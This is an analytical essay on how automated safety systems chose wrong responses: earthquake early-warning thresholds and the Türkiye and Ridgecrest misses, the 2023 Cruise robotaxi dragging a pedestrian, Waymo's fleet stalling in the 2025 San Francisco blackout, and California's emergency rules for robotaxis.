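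USGS's automatic system detected several more false earthquakes in one evening in March 2026 (SFist, *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out*, 2026). Their reported magnitudes were between 3.2 and 3.8, below the minimum for any of the phone channels, and no loud alarms sounded.

### An underestimated earthquake in Türkiye

Google's system uses phones instead of seismic stations. The sensor that a phone uses to rotate its screen can also detect P-waves if the phone is lying still. The phone then sends a signal and its approximate location to a server, which combines signals from many phones to confirm the earthquake and estimate its magnitude. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes two levels of alert. "Be Aware" is for light shaking, while "Take Action" is for stronger shaking and takes over the screen and plays a loud sound. Only Take Action overrides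 a phone's Do Not Disturb setting.

The magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye at 4:17 am on 6 February 2023, and a second large earthquake followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. The alert figures come from the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*.

| Earthquake | Take Action alerts | Be Aware alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7.8, as it happened | 469 | About 500,000 |
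| Second large earthquake | 8,158 | Just under 4 million |
| Magnitude 7.8, simulated later with a revised algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |

The system had estimated the magnitude of the first earthquake at between 4.5 and 4.9. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9, and its strong shaking extends much farther. At the estimated magnitude, only people very close to the epicentre could expect enough shaking for the stronger alert, Take Action, so the software sent it to almost nobody. Ten million people within 98 miles could have received it, with up to 35 seconds of warning.

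A Be Aware alert was little use to someone asleep with their phone on Do Not Disturb. Making every alert loud would still have reached only the half a million people who received one, about a twentieth of the number who should have had the stronger alert. The main fault was the magnitude estimate, which was off by about three units, too large an error for any reasonable shaking threshold to make up for.

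The figures also don't show how many people the alerts would have saved. Many victims were asleep in buildings that collapsed, and the longest available warning of 35 seconds may not be enough to wake up and get out of an upper-floor flat.

Google's researchers published their analysis in *Science* more than two years later, in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025). According to the BBC, they attributed the failure to limitations of the detection algorithms. In 2023 Google had told the BBC that the system "performed well", although BBC reporters had spent months in the affected area without finding anyone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake. The delay matters because other countries may be relying on the same software. Harold Tobin, who directs the seismic network of the American Pacific Northwest,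 asked whether some might decide not to build their own systems because Google already offers one.

The simulation is weak evidence that the revised algorithm would work next time, because the researchers ran it on the earthquake that had prompted the changes. Later earthquakes offer a better test. Stogaitis reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) examines a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in April 2025. The system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, with 90% true positives. These are Google's own evaluations, however, and the magnitude of a 6.2 earthquake is much easier to estimate quickly than that of a 7.8, whose fault may still be breaking when the first alert goes out.

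ShakeAlert had a similar failure in July 2019, when a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, California. The version then in use relied mainly on EPIC, which estimates magnitude from the first 4 to 5 seconds of P-waves at each station. McGuire and colleagues say EPIC's estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if the data links had worked properly. Between 25% and 30% of places with MMI 6 shaking could have received a usable warning, but none of the measured places with MMI 7 or more could have.

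The developers' tests had made this weakness hard to see. They focused on small and moderate earthquakes and scored how accurately the system predicted shaking everywhere. Since most places in any earthquake shake only mildly, the score depended mostly on places where nobody was in danger. The tests helped keep false alerts very rare, but they were a poor measure of how well the system could protect people. After Ridgecrest, the developers added a measure of how many strongly shaken places would get at least 10 seconds of warning.

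### The cost-loss rule

A standard way to set an alert threshold is to compare the cost of alerting with the loss that an alert would prevent. Let p be the probability of damaging shaking, D the loss it would cause without an alert, L the part of that loss that an alert would avoid, and C the cost of alerting, which arises whether or not the shaking comes. The expected losses are:

Without an alert: p × D

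With an alert: C + p × (D − L)

Alerting is better if C + pD − pL is less than pD, which simplifies to

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose an alert would go to a city of one million people (all figures here are invented). Interrupted work, fright and minor accidents cost an average of $2 per person, so C is $2m. If damaging shaking follows, the alert prevents three deaths, valued at $10m each, and 100 serious injuries, valued at $100,000 each, so L is $40m and the threshold is 5%. If the probability of damaging shaking is 3%, the expected saving is $1.2m, which is less than C, so the system should not send the alert. At 10%, the expected saving is $4m, which is more than C, so it should.

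Of the alerts sent when the probability of damage is 10%, about nine in ten would be followed by no damage. Even with a well-chosen threshold, most alerts can look mistaken afterwards, so counting them doesn't show whether the threshold is wrong.

The same calculation can be used to decide when to wait for more data. At a probability of 10%, alerting immediately has an expected net benefit of 0.1 × $40m − $2m = $2m. Suppose that waiting 5 seconds would reveal for certain whether damaging shaking is coming, so that the $2m cost would be incurred only when the alert was needed. Close to the epicentre, the delay might reduce L to $10m. Waiting would then be worth 0.1 × ($10m − $2m) = $0.8m, so the system should alert these people immediately. Far away, where 5 seconds make no difference to L, waiting is worth 0.1 × ($40m − $2m) = $3.8m, so the system should wait. The Alert Pause follows this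 pattern, putting speed first within 100 km and accuracy first beyond that.

This rule is also why different channels have different thresholds. A silent alert causes very little disruption, so it can go out at a low probability. But at 4:17 am it prevents very little harm, since most people won't notice it. Holding a train delays passengers by a few minutes and may prevent a derailment.

### Counting only lives

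Someone who puts life first may refuse to weigh inconvenience valued at $2 against a death. If the only harms from an alert are lost time and annoyance, that refusal leads to the any-chance rule that Huemer criticises, and phones would sound for almost every tremor.

McGuire and colleagues recognise the same problem in the measure they added after Ridgecrest. A system could score best on early warnings for strongly shaken places by alerting people at huge distances for small earthquakes. They therefore also track the share of alerts that arrive before light or moderate shaking, which falls if the system alerts many people who feel little. New software should improve the first measure without making the second significantly worse.

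But an unnecessary alert could also cost lives, if it leads people to ignore a later one or switch alerts off. Suppose an alert saves three lives when damaging shaking comes, and each unnecessary alert costs k lives in future earthquakes. Counting only deaths, the system should send the alert if

3 × p > k × (1 − p), or p > k / (3 + k)

| Future lives lost per unnecessary alert (k) | Alert if the probability of damaging shaking exceeds |
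|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 3 | 50% |

The thresholds range from zero to 50%, even though life comes first in every row and money has no weight. Putting life first doesn't determine the threshold, because sending an alert and withholding one may both endanger lives. The choice of threshold depends on how people respond to unnecessary alerts.

### Evidence on false alarms

After the Nevada alert, Representative Mullin said that "alert fatigue and false alarms are a real issue" (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). He may be right, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is for earthquake alerts. McGuire and colleagues expect heavy over-alerting to have negative consequences such as alert fatigue, but say these are "not yet well understood" in earthquake early warning. The study they cite, by Ripberger and colleagues (2015), was about tornado warnings. People usually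 have several minutes to look for confirmation before they act on a tornado warning, so the results may not carry over to alerts they must act on within seconds.

The largest body of evidence from real earthquake alerts is Google's user survey, with more than 1.5 million responses. Stogaitis reports that 85% of respondents found the alerts very helpful, as did 79% of those who received an alert but felt no earthquake. After a Take Action alert, the most common response was to drop, cover and hold on.

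This suggests that people don't resent every alert they turn out not to need, but the survey didn't test whether those who called an alert helpful would take cover when another arrived a year later. People who find alerts annoying may also be less likely to answer the survey, and those who have switched alerts off never see it. The 79% had received an alert for a real earthquake that was too weak or too distant to feel, and they may be less forgiving of an alert for one that never happened.

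Failing to warn people may also damage trust. Someone in Türkiye whose phone gave no warning in February 2023 has reason to doubt the next alert, or to doubt that they are safe when no alert comes. If missed warnings do damage trust, a higher threshold could lead to deaths through that damage as well as through the missed warnings themselves, and the formula would need another term for the lost trust.

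ShakeAlert's operators can now measure part of the effect, because the false alert of December 2025 and the real one of June 2026 both reached phones in the Bay Area. MyShake's operators could count how many users removed the app or turned off its alerts after December, and compare them with users just outside the area of the false alert. A survey of both groups could then show whether they took cover after the June alert. That would give a rough estimate of k for one false alert in one region, but it would not show the effect of ten false alerts.

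Some improvements don't depend on k. A higher threshold that removes unnecessary alerts without delaying or losing any useful ones is better however harmful false alarms are. McGuire and colleagues found that raising the magnitude threshold to about 5.5 would not harm performance in large earthquakes, because the first estimate usually exceeds that level. But it would not have prevented the false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake or the alert sent to the Bay Area in June 2026.

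An early magnitude estimate can also exceed the alert threshold by only a small margin. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* reports that when a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, the first estimate came 15 seconds after the earthquake began and was only 5.6. With a threshold of 5.5, Google's system would have sent no alerts in Türkiye, because its estimate there never rose above 4.9.

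## The Cruise robotaxi of October 2023: the wrong emergency response

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi's software misjudged where the impact had occurred, so the taxi followed an emergency rule to pull over and clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. Google's system also acted on a wrong estimate in Türkiye, where it sent few loud alerts because it applied its thresholds to a magnitude that was far too low.

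Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated the taxi, which had nobody on board. Cruise (2024) published a redacted analysis of the event by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging.

### Stay still or pull over

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), after a collision the car would often pull over out of traffic, and in other cases it would stop and stay in place. The response depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was on the car and how severe the collision seemed.

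Staying still and pulling over are both safety rules. A car that stays still can't do further harm to somebody lying under or against it. A car that pulls over is less likely to cause a second crash, and it leaves the road open for ambulances. Pulling over makes sense if another vehicle scrapes the taxi's door and drives on, but it is one of the worst things the taxi could do if a person has gone under the front bumper.

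According to Exponent, the software graded each collision by how likely it was to have injured someone. It sorted objects into two groups, large objects (including motor vehicles) and vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians), and treated anything it couldn't identify as a vulnerable road user. It also estimated whether the impact was to the front, rear, left or right. In this event, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to a less severe response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road before it parks.

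The goal of such a manoeuvre is to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. A car parked at the kerb satisfies the definition even if it injured someone on the way there.

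### The collision and the pullover

The pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her without braking. Times in the table start when the taxi first touched her.

| Seconds | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
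| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A wheel fault triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for the last time | 0 |

To avoid her completely, the taxi would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane, but it started about half a second later. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman criticizes the software because it tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian on paths that were likely to meet but did not account for a possible collision, and because the taxi kept its speed while she was hit in the next lane. This criticism concerns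 the first impact, and the dragging has a separate explanation.

After the Nissan hit her, the software identified and tracked the pedestrian only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead. But the collision detection system used the tracking data to locate the impact. The taxi's lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, could detect almost nothing of her at that point except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, even though another part of the software had just braked for an object in front.

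The side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. After a pause of 0.05 seconds, the taxi moved off with the pedestrian underneath.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the camera on the taxi's left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the taxi, but it neither classified nor tracked them. It also failed to recognise her when her body resisted the taxi's motion and set off the traction control. The taxi stopped dragging her only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

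The taxi might otherwise have gone much farther. Cruise's cars were programmed to drive up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise published with Exponent's.

### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), which states that further movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

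The remedy was an update to the same subsystem. Cruise says that with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. That is an easy standard to meet, because the engineers already knew exactly which event the software had to handle.

The recall doesn't show whether Cruise corrected how the software located impacts or changed what the car did afterwards. The subsystem both detected the collision and selected the response, so an update could have changed either function.

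The failure was rare. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a month would have one about every ten months at the higher rate and about every eight years at the lower. Ordinary test driving could easily miss a fault like this, so designers have to look for it by asking what the car would do if its information about a collision were wrong.

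### A wrong rank or a wrong belief

The failure could have been either a wrong rank, in which Cruise's designers put clearing the lane above checking for a person, or a wrong trigger, in which the ranking was sound but a false belief set off the wrong rule. "Belief" here means only what the software had recorded about the world, such as the side of the impact or the edge of the lane.

Exponent's findings mostly support the wrong trigger as the explanation. Exponent says the root cause of the pullover was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, and that the map error contributed. The rules for frontal impacts would have kept the taxi still. The software also graded collisions by the likelihood of injury and treated every unidentified object as a possible pedestrian, as designers who put life first would want. The software misjudged where the pedestrian was, but because of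 that precaution, Exponent says, its trouble recognising her as a person did not contribute to the pullover.

But the same precaution is also evidence that the software's priorities were in the wrong order. If the software treated whatever it had hit as a vulnerable road user, its own records showed that the taxi had just struck a possible pedestrian with its side. Somebody struck by the side of a car may well be lying next to its wheels, yet the taxi moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping, without first locating that person. The rule for side impacts therefore seems to have let the taxi clear the lane before anyone had checked that it was safe to move. Much of the passage on how the software chose its response is redacted, so outsiders can't confirm this from the rules themselves.

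Exponent says that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have continued without investigating. The driver might not have known any better than the software where the pedestrian was, but would have got out and looked rather than acting on a best guess, as the taxi did.

Cruise says its cars were designed to "minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible" after a collision, but it doesn't rank the two or say how much disruption is acceptable for a small gain in safety. Koopman speculates that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have pushed the designers towards having the cars move after a crash, but neither of the reports he draws on documents such a decision.

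Even if the ranking was wrong, Cruise did not necessarily put convenience above life, because a stationary car can cause a crash and pulling over can prevent one. The available evidence suggests that this danger is fairly small. NHTSA reviewed incidents in which Cruise cars became immobilised and found that none had led to a crash or an injury, although it said the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and how visible it is. A review of crashes and injuries could also miss the harm done when a stranded car delays an ambulance.

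A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two dangers compare. Suppose that pulling over would seriously injure a trapped person eight times in ten, and that staying in the lane for half a minute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury in a second crash. If p is the probability that somebody is trapped, pulling over is safer only if

0.8 × p < 0.0001, or p < 1 in 8,000

After most scrapes between two cars, p may well be that low, but it is surely much higher after a collision with a possible pedestrian whom the software has lost track of. The software judged a side impact to be the most likely explanation of the collision, and the taxi responded on that basis. The decision should have depended on the chance that this explanation was wrong.

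### What a new order would have changed

The simplest way to correct the ranking is to put "do not move if there is a person under or against the car" above "clear the lane". This change alone would probably not have helped the pedestrian, because the software had no record of a person under the taxi. Staying still and pulling over would have tied on the higher rule, so the taxi would have followed the lower one and pulled over. The car in Skalse and colleagues' Intersection experiment failed in a similar way, following a lower objective because its program could not identify the safer actions.

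The table lists this change beside four others. The results are inferences from Exponent's account, since nobody has published a simulation of them.

| Change | Would the taxi have stayed still? |
|---|---|
| The software reads the impact as frontal | Yes, it would have made an emergency stop |
| The map labels the lane edge correctly | Probably, because it was already in the outermost lane |
| Avoiding a detected person ranks above clearing the lane | Probably not, because the software was not tracking anyone there |
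| After hitting a possible person, the car may not move until that person has a known, safe position | Yes, despite both errors |
| After any collision, the car waits for a remote worker | Probably, if the worker understood the situation |

The fourth change works because the taxi would need evidence that moving was safe before it moved. Ranking life first, on its own, would stop the taxi only if there were evidence that moving was dangerous. In a rulebook, which ranks some rules and leaves others unranked, designers could place this rule above clearing the lane without settling the rest of the order. But the result depends on what the rule requires when the software can't determine whether moving is safe, and a designer could get that wrong even with life at the top of the list.

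This is close to what Koopman recommends. He argues that a minimal risk condition is inadequate as a fixed strategy in complex situations, because a collision leaves so much uncertain. He says a car should not move again until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified, whatever the public pressure to keep traffic moving. Remote workers connected within about 5 seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman relies on the same two reports and had no access to the software, so he bases his case for waiting on the sequence of events.

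A remote worker can also make mistakes. According to Cruise's notes from the next morning, its remote assistance team had described the event as a minor collision. Waiting would have helped only if the person watching had noticed the pedestrian and kept the taxi in place. Emergency crews later asked for the taxi to be kept in place, and remote staff did so.

Waiting after every collision with a pedestrian would have caused few delays. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which summarizes an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, reports five such collisions, three of which caused injuries. The cars would have waited more than five times, because the software treated any small or unidentified object as a possible person, so a car that hit a traffic cone would also have waited.

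Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, later had a similar problem. On 8 May 2025 an e-scooter rider collided with one of its stationary robotaxis and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but stopped without touching the rider again, according to heise online's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that under certain rare conditions, a stopped vehicle could set off without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. A separate system detected impacts and notified remote staff. Zoox's remedy was meant to correct both the vehicle's belief, by improving tracking, and its rule, by doing more to prevent movement when a vulnerable road user is near.

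A rule that keeps a car stopped when it lacks information can itself cause harm if many cars stop at once, as when Waymo's robotaxis stalled across San Francisco during the December 2025 blackout.

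## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city. Driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a division of Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Hundreds of them were following a rule that made them wait for a remote worker. They helped to block the streets, and at least three got in the way of emergency crews. Yet waiting for a remote worker would probably have kept the Cruise taxi from dragging a pedestrian in 2023.

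### One check and hundreds of checks

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request a "confirmation check" before it crosses. A remote worker then sends the car a signal about the safest action but does not steer it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The car stays where it is until the answer arrives.

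This is a sensible precaution for a single car. If the software has mistaken a working signal for a dead one, traffic on the other road may have a green light, and waiting a few seconds does little harm. The precaution causes problems when many cars send requests at once.

Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote workers and each check takes 30 seconds, so the workers can answer 80 requests a minute. All the numbers in this example are invented. On a normal day, each car drives for 100 minutes between requests. The workers receive about eight requests a minute and answer them immediately, so about four cars are stopped for a check at any moment.

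In a blackout, each car drives for only 5 minutes before it needs another check. If workers answered immediately, the 800 cars would make about 145 requests a minute, but the workers can handle only 80. A queue builds up until the waiting reduces requests to that rate, at which point each car gets one answer every 10 minutes. It drives for 5 of those minutes and stands still for the other 5, so half the fleet is stationary at any time.

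| Driving time between requests | Time standing at each request | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 30 seconds | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 38 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 400 |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 640 |

Between the second row and the third, the driving time between requests halves, but the number of standing cars rises more than tenfold because the workers are already handling as many requests as they can. These figures are for requests that arrive at a steady rate. If requests came in bursts, some cars would have to wait even at the second row's request rate.

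A traffic jam can also slow the workers down. If a crowded junction takes a minute to assess, the cars in the third row wait 15 minutes at each request, and 600 of them are stationary. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith warns that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause spiralling delays, worse than a shortage of workers alone would suggest. He also noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco were blocking others. A blocked car can't move even after a worker tells it to go.

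### From noon to the suspension of service

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars crossed junctions without notable problems. At about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back because its own buildings were losing power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the remote workers fell behind. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

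In the queue example, waiting begins abruptly once requests exceed capacity, which could explain how a fleet might cope for five hours and then fail within the next hour. But Waymo has not published the number of requests per minute, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and several outside experts at first told Axios that the cars had probably lost contact with the remote workers. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. It also reports that over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which would be surprising if most of the cars had been out of contact for long.

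The city's Department of Emergency Management called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The department's director gave these figures at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo told the same hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the overload that left cars standing in the road also made it harder for responders to report them. Members of the public also called 911 about the cars, which tied up lines that other callers needed, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*.

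Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had heard Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, so he called the company's chief executive directly and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately. He said the company complied.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. None of these accounts links a death or injury to the delays.

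### More stops than cars

SFCTA also states that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. That can't be right if Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, as Axios reported at the time. The figure almost certainly comes from Waymo's filing, in which the company counted 1,593 "stoppage events" between noon and 11 pm. The state defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, which works out to an average of nearly two stoppage events per car.

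The number of retrievals supports this reading. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases where someone had to collect a car by hand, just under 4% of 1,593. That matches Waymo's statement that the car drove on after over 96% of the stops.

Neither number measures how much the cars obstructed traffic. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way. But the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes and treats a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. At two minutes or more each, the stops added up to at least 53 hours, and the true total could be several times that.

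Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if each of the 1,593 stops had been at a different dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait. Waymo can fairly say that the great majority of crossings succeeded, but that rate is a poor measure of the danger to the city, because three badly placed cars out of 829 delayed an ambulance and two fire crews.

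### People the cars did not count

Each car's wait protected its passengers and the people at the junction. Waymo has a good record of protecting people near its cars. Axios (2026) reported that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found the cars are involved in fewer crashes than human drivers. But a patient waiting for an ambulance may be a mile from the nearest robotaxi, and the rule as Waymo describes it doesn't take that patient into account.

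The rule has the wrong scope. If the software counts only the people near the car, a longer wait merely delays them, so any reduction in the risk of a crash justifies it. But the delay also endangers the patient's life. Putting life first would not have corrected the rule, because the car was already giving priority to the lives it counted.

The omission can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing a dark junction without a check has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone and that a check halves it. A thousand checks then prevent 0.0005 expected deaths. If the resulting queue delays one ambulance by 40 minutes, and the delay adds one percentage point to the patient's chance of dying, the queue causes 0.01 expected deaths, 20 times as many as the checks prevent. On a normal day, the same thousand checks delay no ambulance and are worth making.

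Once the remote workers are at their limit, each request for a check makes one car slightly safer but lengthens the wait for the cars behind it. A car can't take that delay into account without data on how many others are making requests. Human drivers hesitate at dark signals too, but they don't all need an answer from the same few dozen people. Hundreds of Waymo's cars failed together because they depended on one rule and one group of workers. The false earthquake alert in Nevada had a similar weakness, since three of its five readings passed through the same faulty communications.

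Waymo has not published how its software balances waiting against blocking a street, so this diagnosis is based on the company's description of the rule and on what the cars did. Testimony at the March hearing suggests that its managers also put passengers first. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations, which was why it had not immediately cancelled trips and paused the service. Waymo did consider other people too, and said in its December post that it suspended the service partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. But people made that decision almost an hour after the surge began, and the cars' rule stayed the same.

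### What Waymo changed and what it kept private

Waymo says that it set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of checks they request. It also now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can step in sooner.

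Reducing requests should help a great deal if the fleet is near the part of the queue table where a small change in requests greatly changes the length of the queue. In the example, increasing the driving time between checks from 5 minutes to 10 cuts the number of standing cars from 400 to 38. Hiring would also work, but the company would need 73 workers instead of 40 to answer every request immediately. With fewer checks, the cars cross more junctions without a worker checking. The added risk is small in the invented calculation, but only Waymo has the data to estimate the real risk.

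The new alert may come late because it is triggered by a surge in requests, which happens only when the queue is about to form or has already formed. On 20 December, the first signals had been dark for five hours before requests surged. Marking a region early would avoid that delay, but the information would still have to reach the cars. Koopman called the blackout a preview of what would happen in an earthquake, which could bring down the mobile network as well as the power supply.

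Waymo told the hearing that it was also training its hotline staff and creating a triage system for operational problems. In the queue example, triage wouldn't reduce the number of cars waiting, but it could put a car blocking a fire engine ahead of one on a quiet side street. Bryant Walker Smith argues that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

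The company has been slow to release figures. In early January it would not tell reporters how many cars had stalled or give a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It claimed confidentiality before the utilities commission on 9 January, then chose to publish the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, its representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose three things that supervisors, the members of the city's legislature, had asked about:

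- how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic
- the ratio of remote workers to cars
- when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster

The first would show how much harm the 1,593 stops did, and the other two would help outsiders judge whether the next surge will overwhelm the workers again. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It isn't clear whether that is the whole staff or the number on duty at one time, and the same people may serve cars in other cities.

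### California's rules for emergency zones

California had passed a law on driverless cars at emergencies the year before the blackout. Assembly Bill 1777 became section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code and took effect on 1 July 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, wrote the same duties into regulations that it adopted on 28 April. FindLaw publishes the text of the statute, and the matching regulation is section 228.08 of the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Under these rules, a robotaxi company must:

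- answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, with a person who knows the status of its cars
- fit each car with a voice link through which a responder at the scene can reach a remote worker within 30 seconds
- make sure the remote worker can immobilise the car, let the responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs
- give police and firefighters access to any manual override in the car, and train them to use it
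- direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message

A geofence is a boundary on a map that keeps vehicles out of an area. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders may send a geofencing message. They can identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates, and must state how long the restriction will last.

The rules widen the range of things the cars respond to without changing the software's priorities. A firefighter who knows people are trapped in a building can now close the street to robotaxis, even though the cars have no record of those people. The mayor's phone call in December had a similar effect, but only because he could reach the chief executive.

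The hotline rule's 30-second limit would have helped that night, when one caller waited 53 minutes, but it applies only to calls from emergency officials. A car's own request for confirmation has no time limit under these provisions, so a company could answer every firefighter promptly while hundreds of its cars stood at dark junctions.

Clearing a large area would have been harder, because a car leaving the blacked-out part of the city would have had to cross more dark signals and might have requested a check at some of them. In the queue example, a car 15 minutes' drive from the boundary needs three checks and takes about 30 minutes to get out, although the time would fall as other cars left. An order to avoid the few blocks around a fire is a better use of the rule, since it keeps away cars that haven't yet arrived.

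Inside Global Tech, a law-firm publication, suggests that federal law may override some of the design requirements, such as the voice link, because the federal government regulates how vehicles are built.

### Cars that cannot leave and orders that are wrong

The California DMV's announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that any car already inside a zone "must exit", but the statute requires the company only to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes.

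The California DMV made this distinction deliberately. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that an earlier draft's definition of an avoidance area went further than the statute. The department agreed and changed the definition to a duty to issue direction. A company that sends the instruction after 90 seconds therefore appears to have complied, even if a car remains boxed in for an hour.

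Three days after the rules took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in a parking area at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The mayor wrote that others got stuck in travel lanes and that the city's shuttle buses were trapped in the gridlock. The president of the firefighters' union said that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that some of the cars ran out of battery in the traffic and had to be towed.

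There was no blackout that evening, so Waymo's changes for dark signals could not have prevented the jam. A geofencing message also could not have moved a car with a flat battery or one hemmed in by traffic, and the statute doesn't address either case. Responders could ask a remote worker to move the car, or use the override if it has one, but both need a working vehicle and some free road. The DMV can still restrict or suspend a company's permit if it considers the company's operation an unreasonable risk, whether or not the company issued its direction on time.

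A later law, Senate Bill 1246, partly fills the gap. It will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). It also requires companies to have local technicians and to notify the authorities when a whole system fails. The law makes companies responsible for whether their cars move, but it doesn't take effect until 1 July 2028 and won't penalise obstructions of 30 minutes or less.

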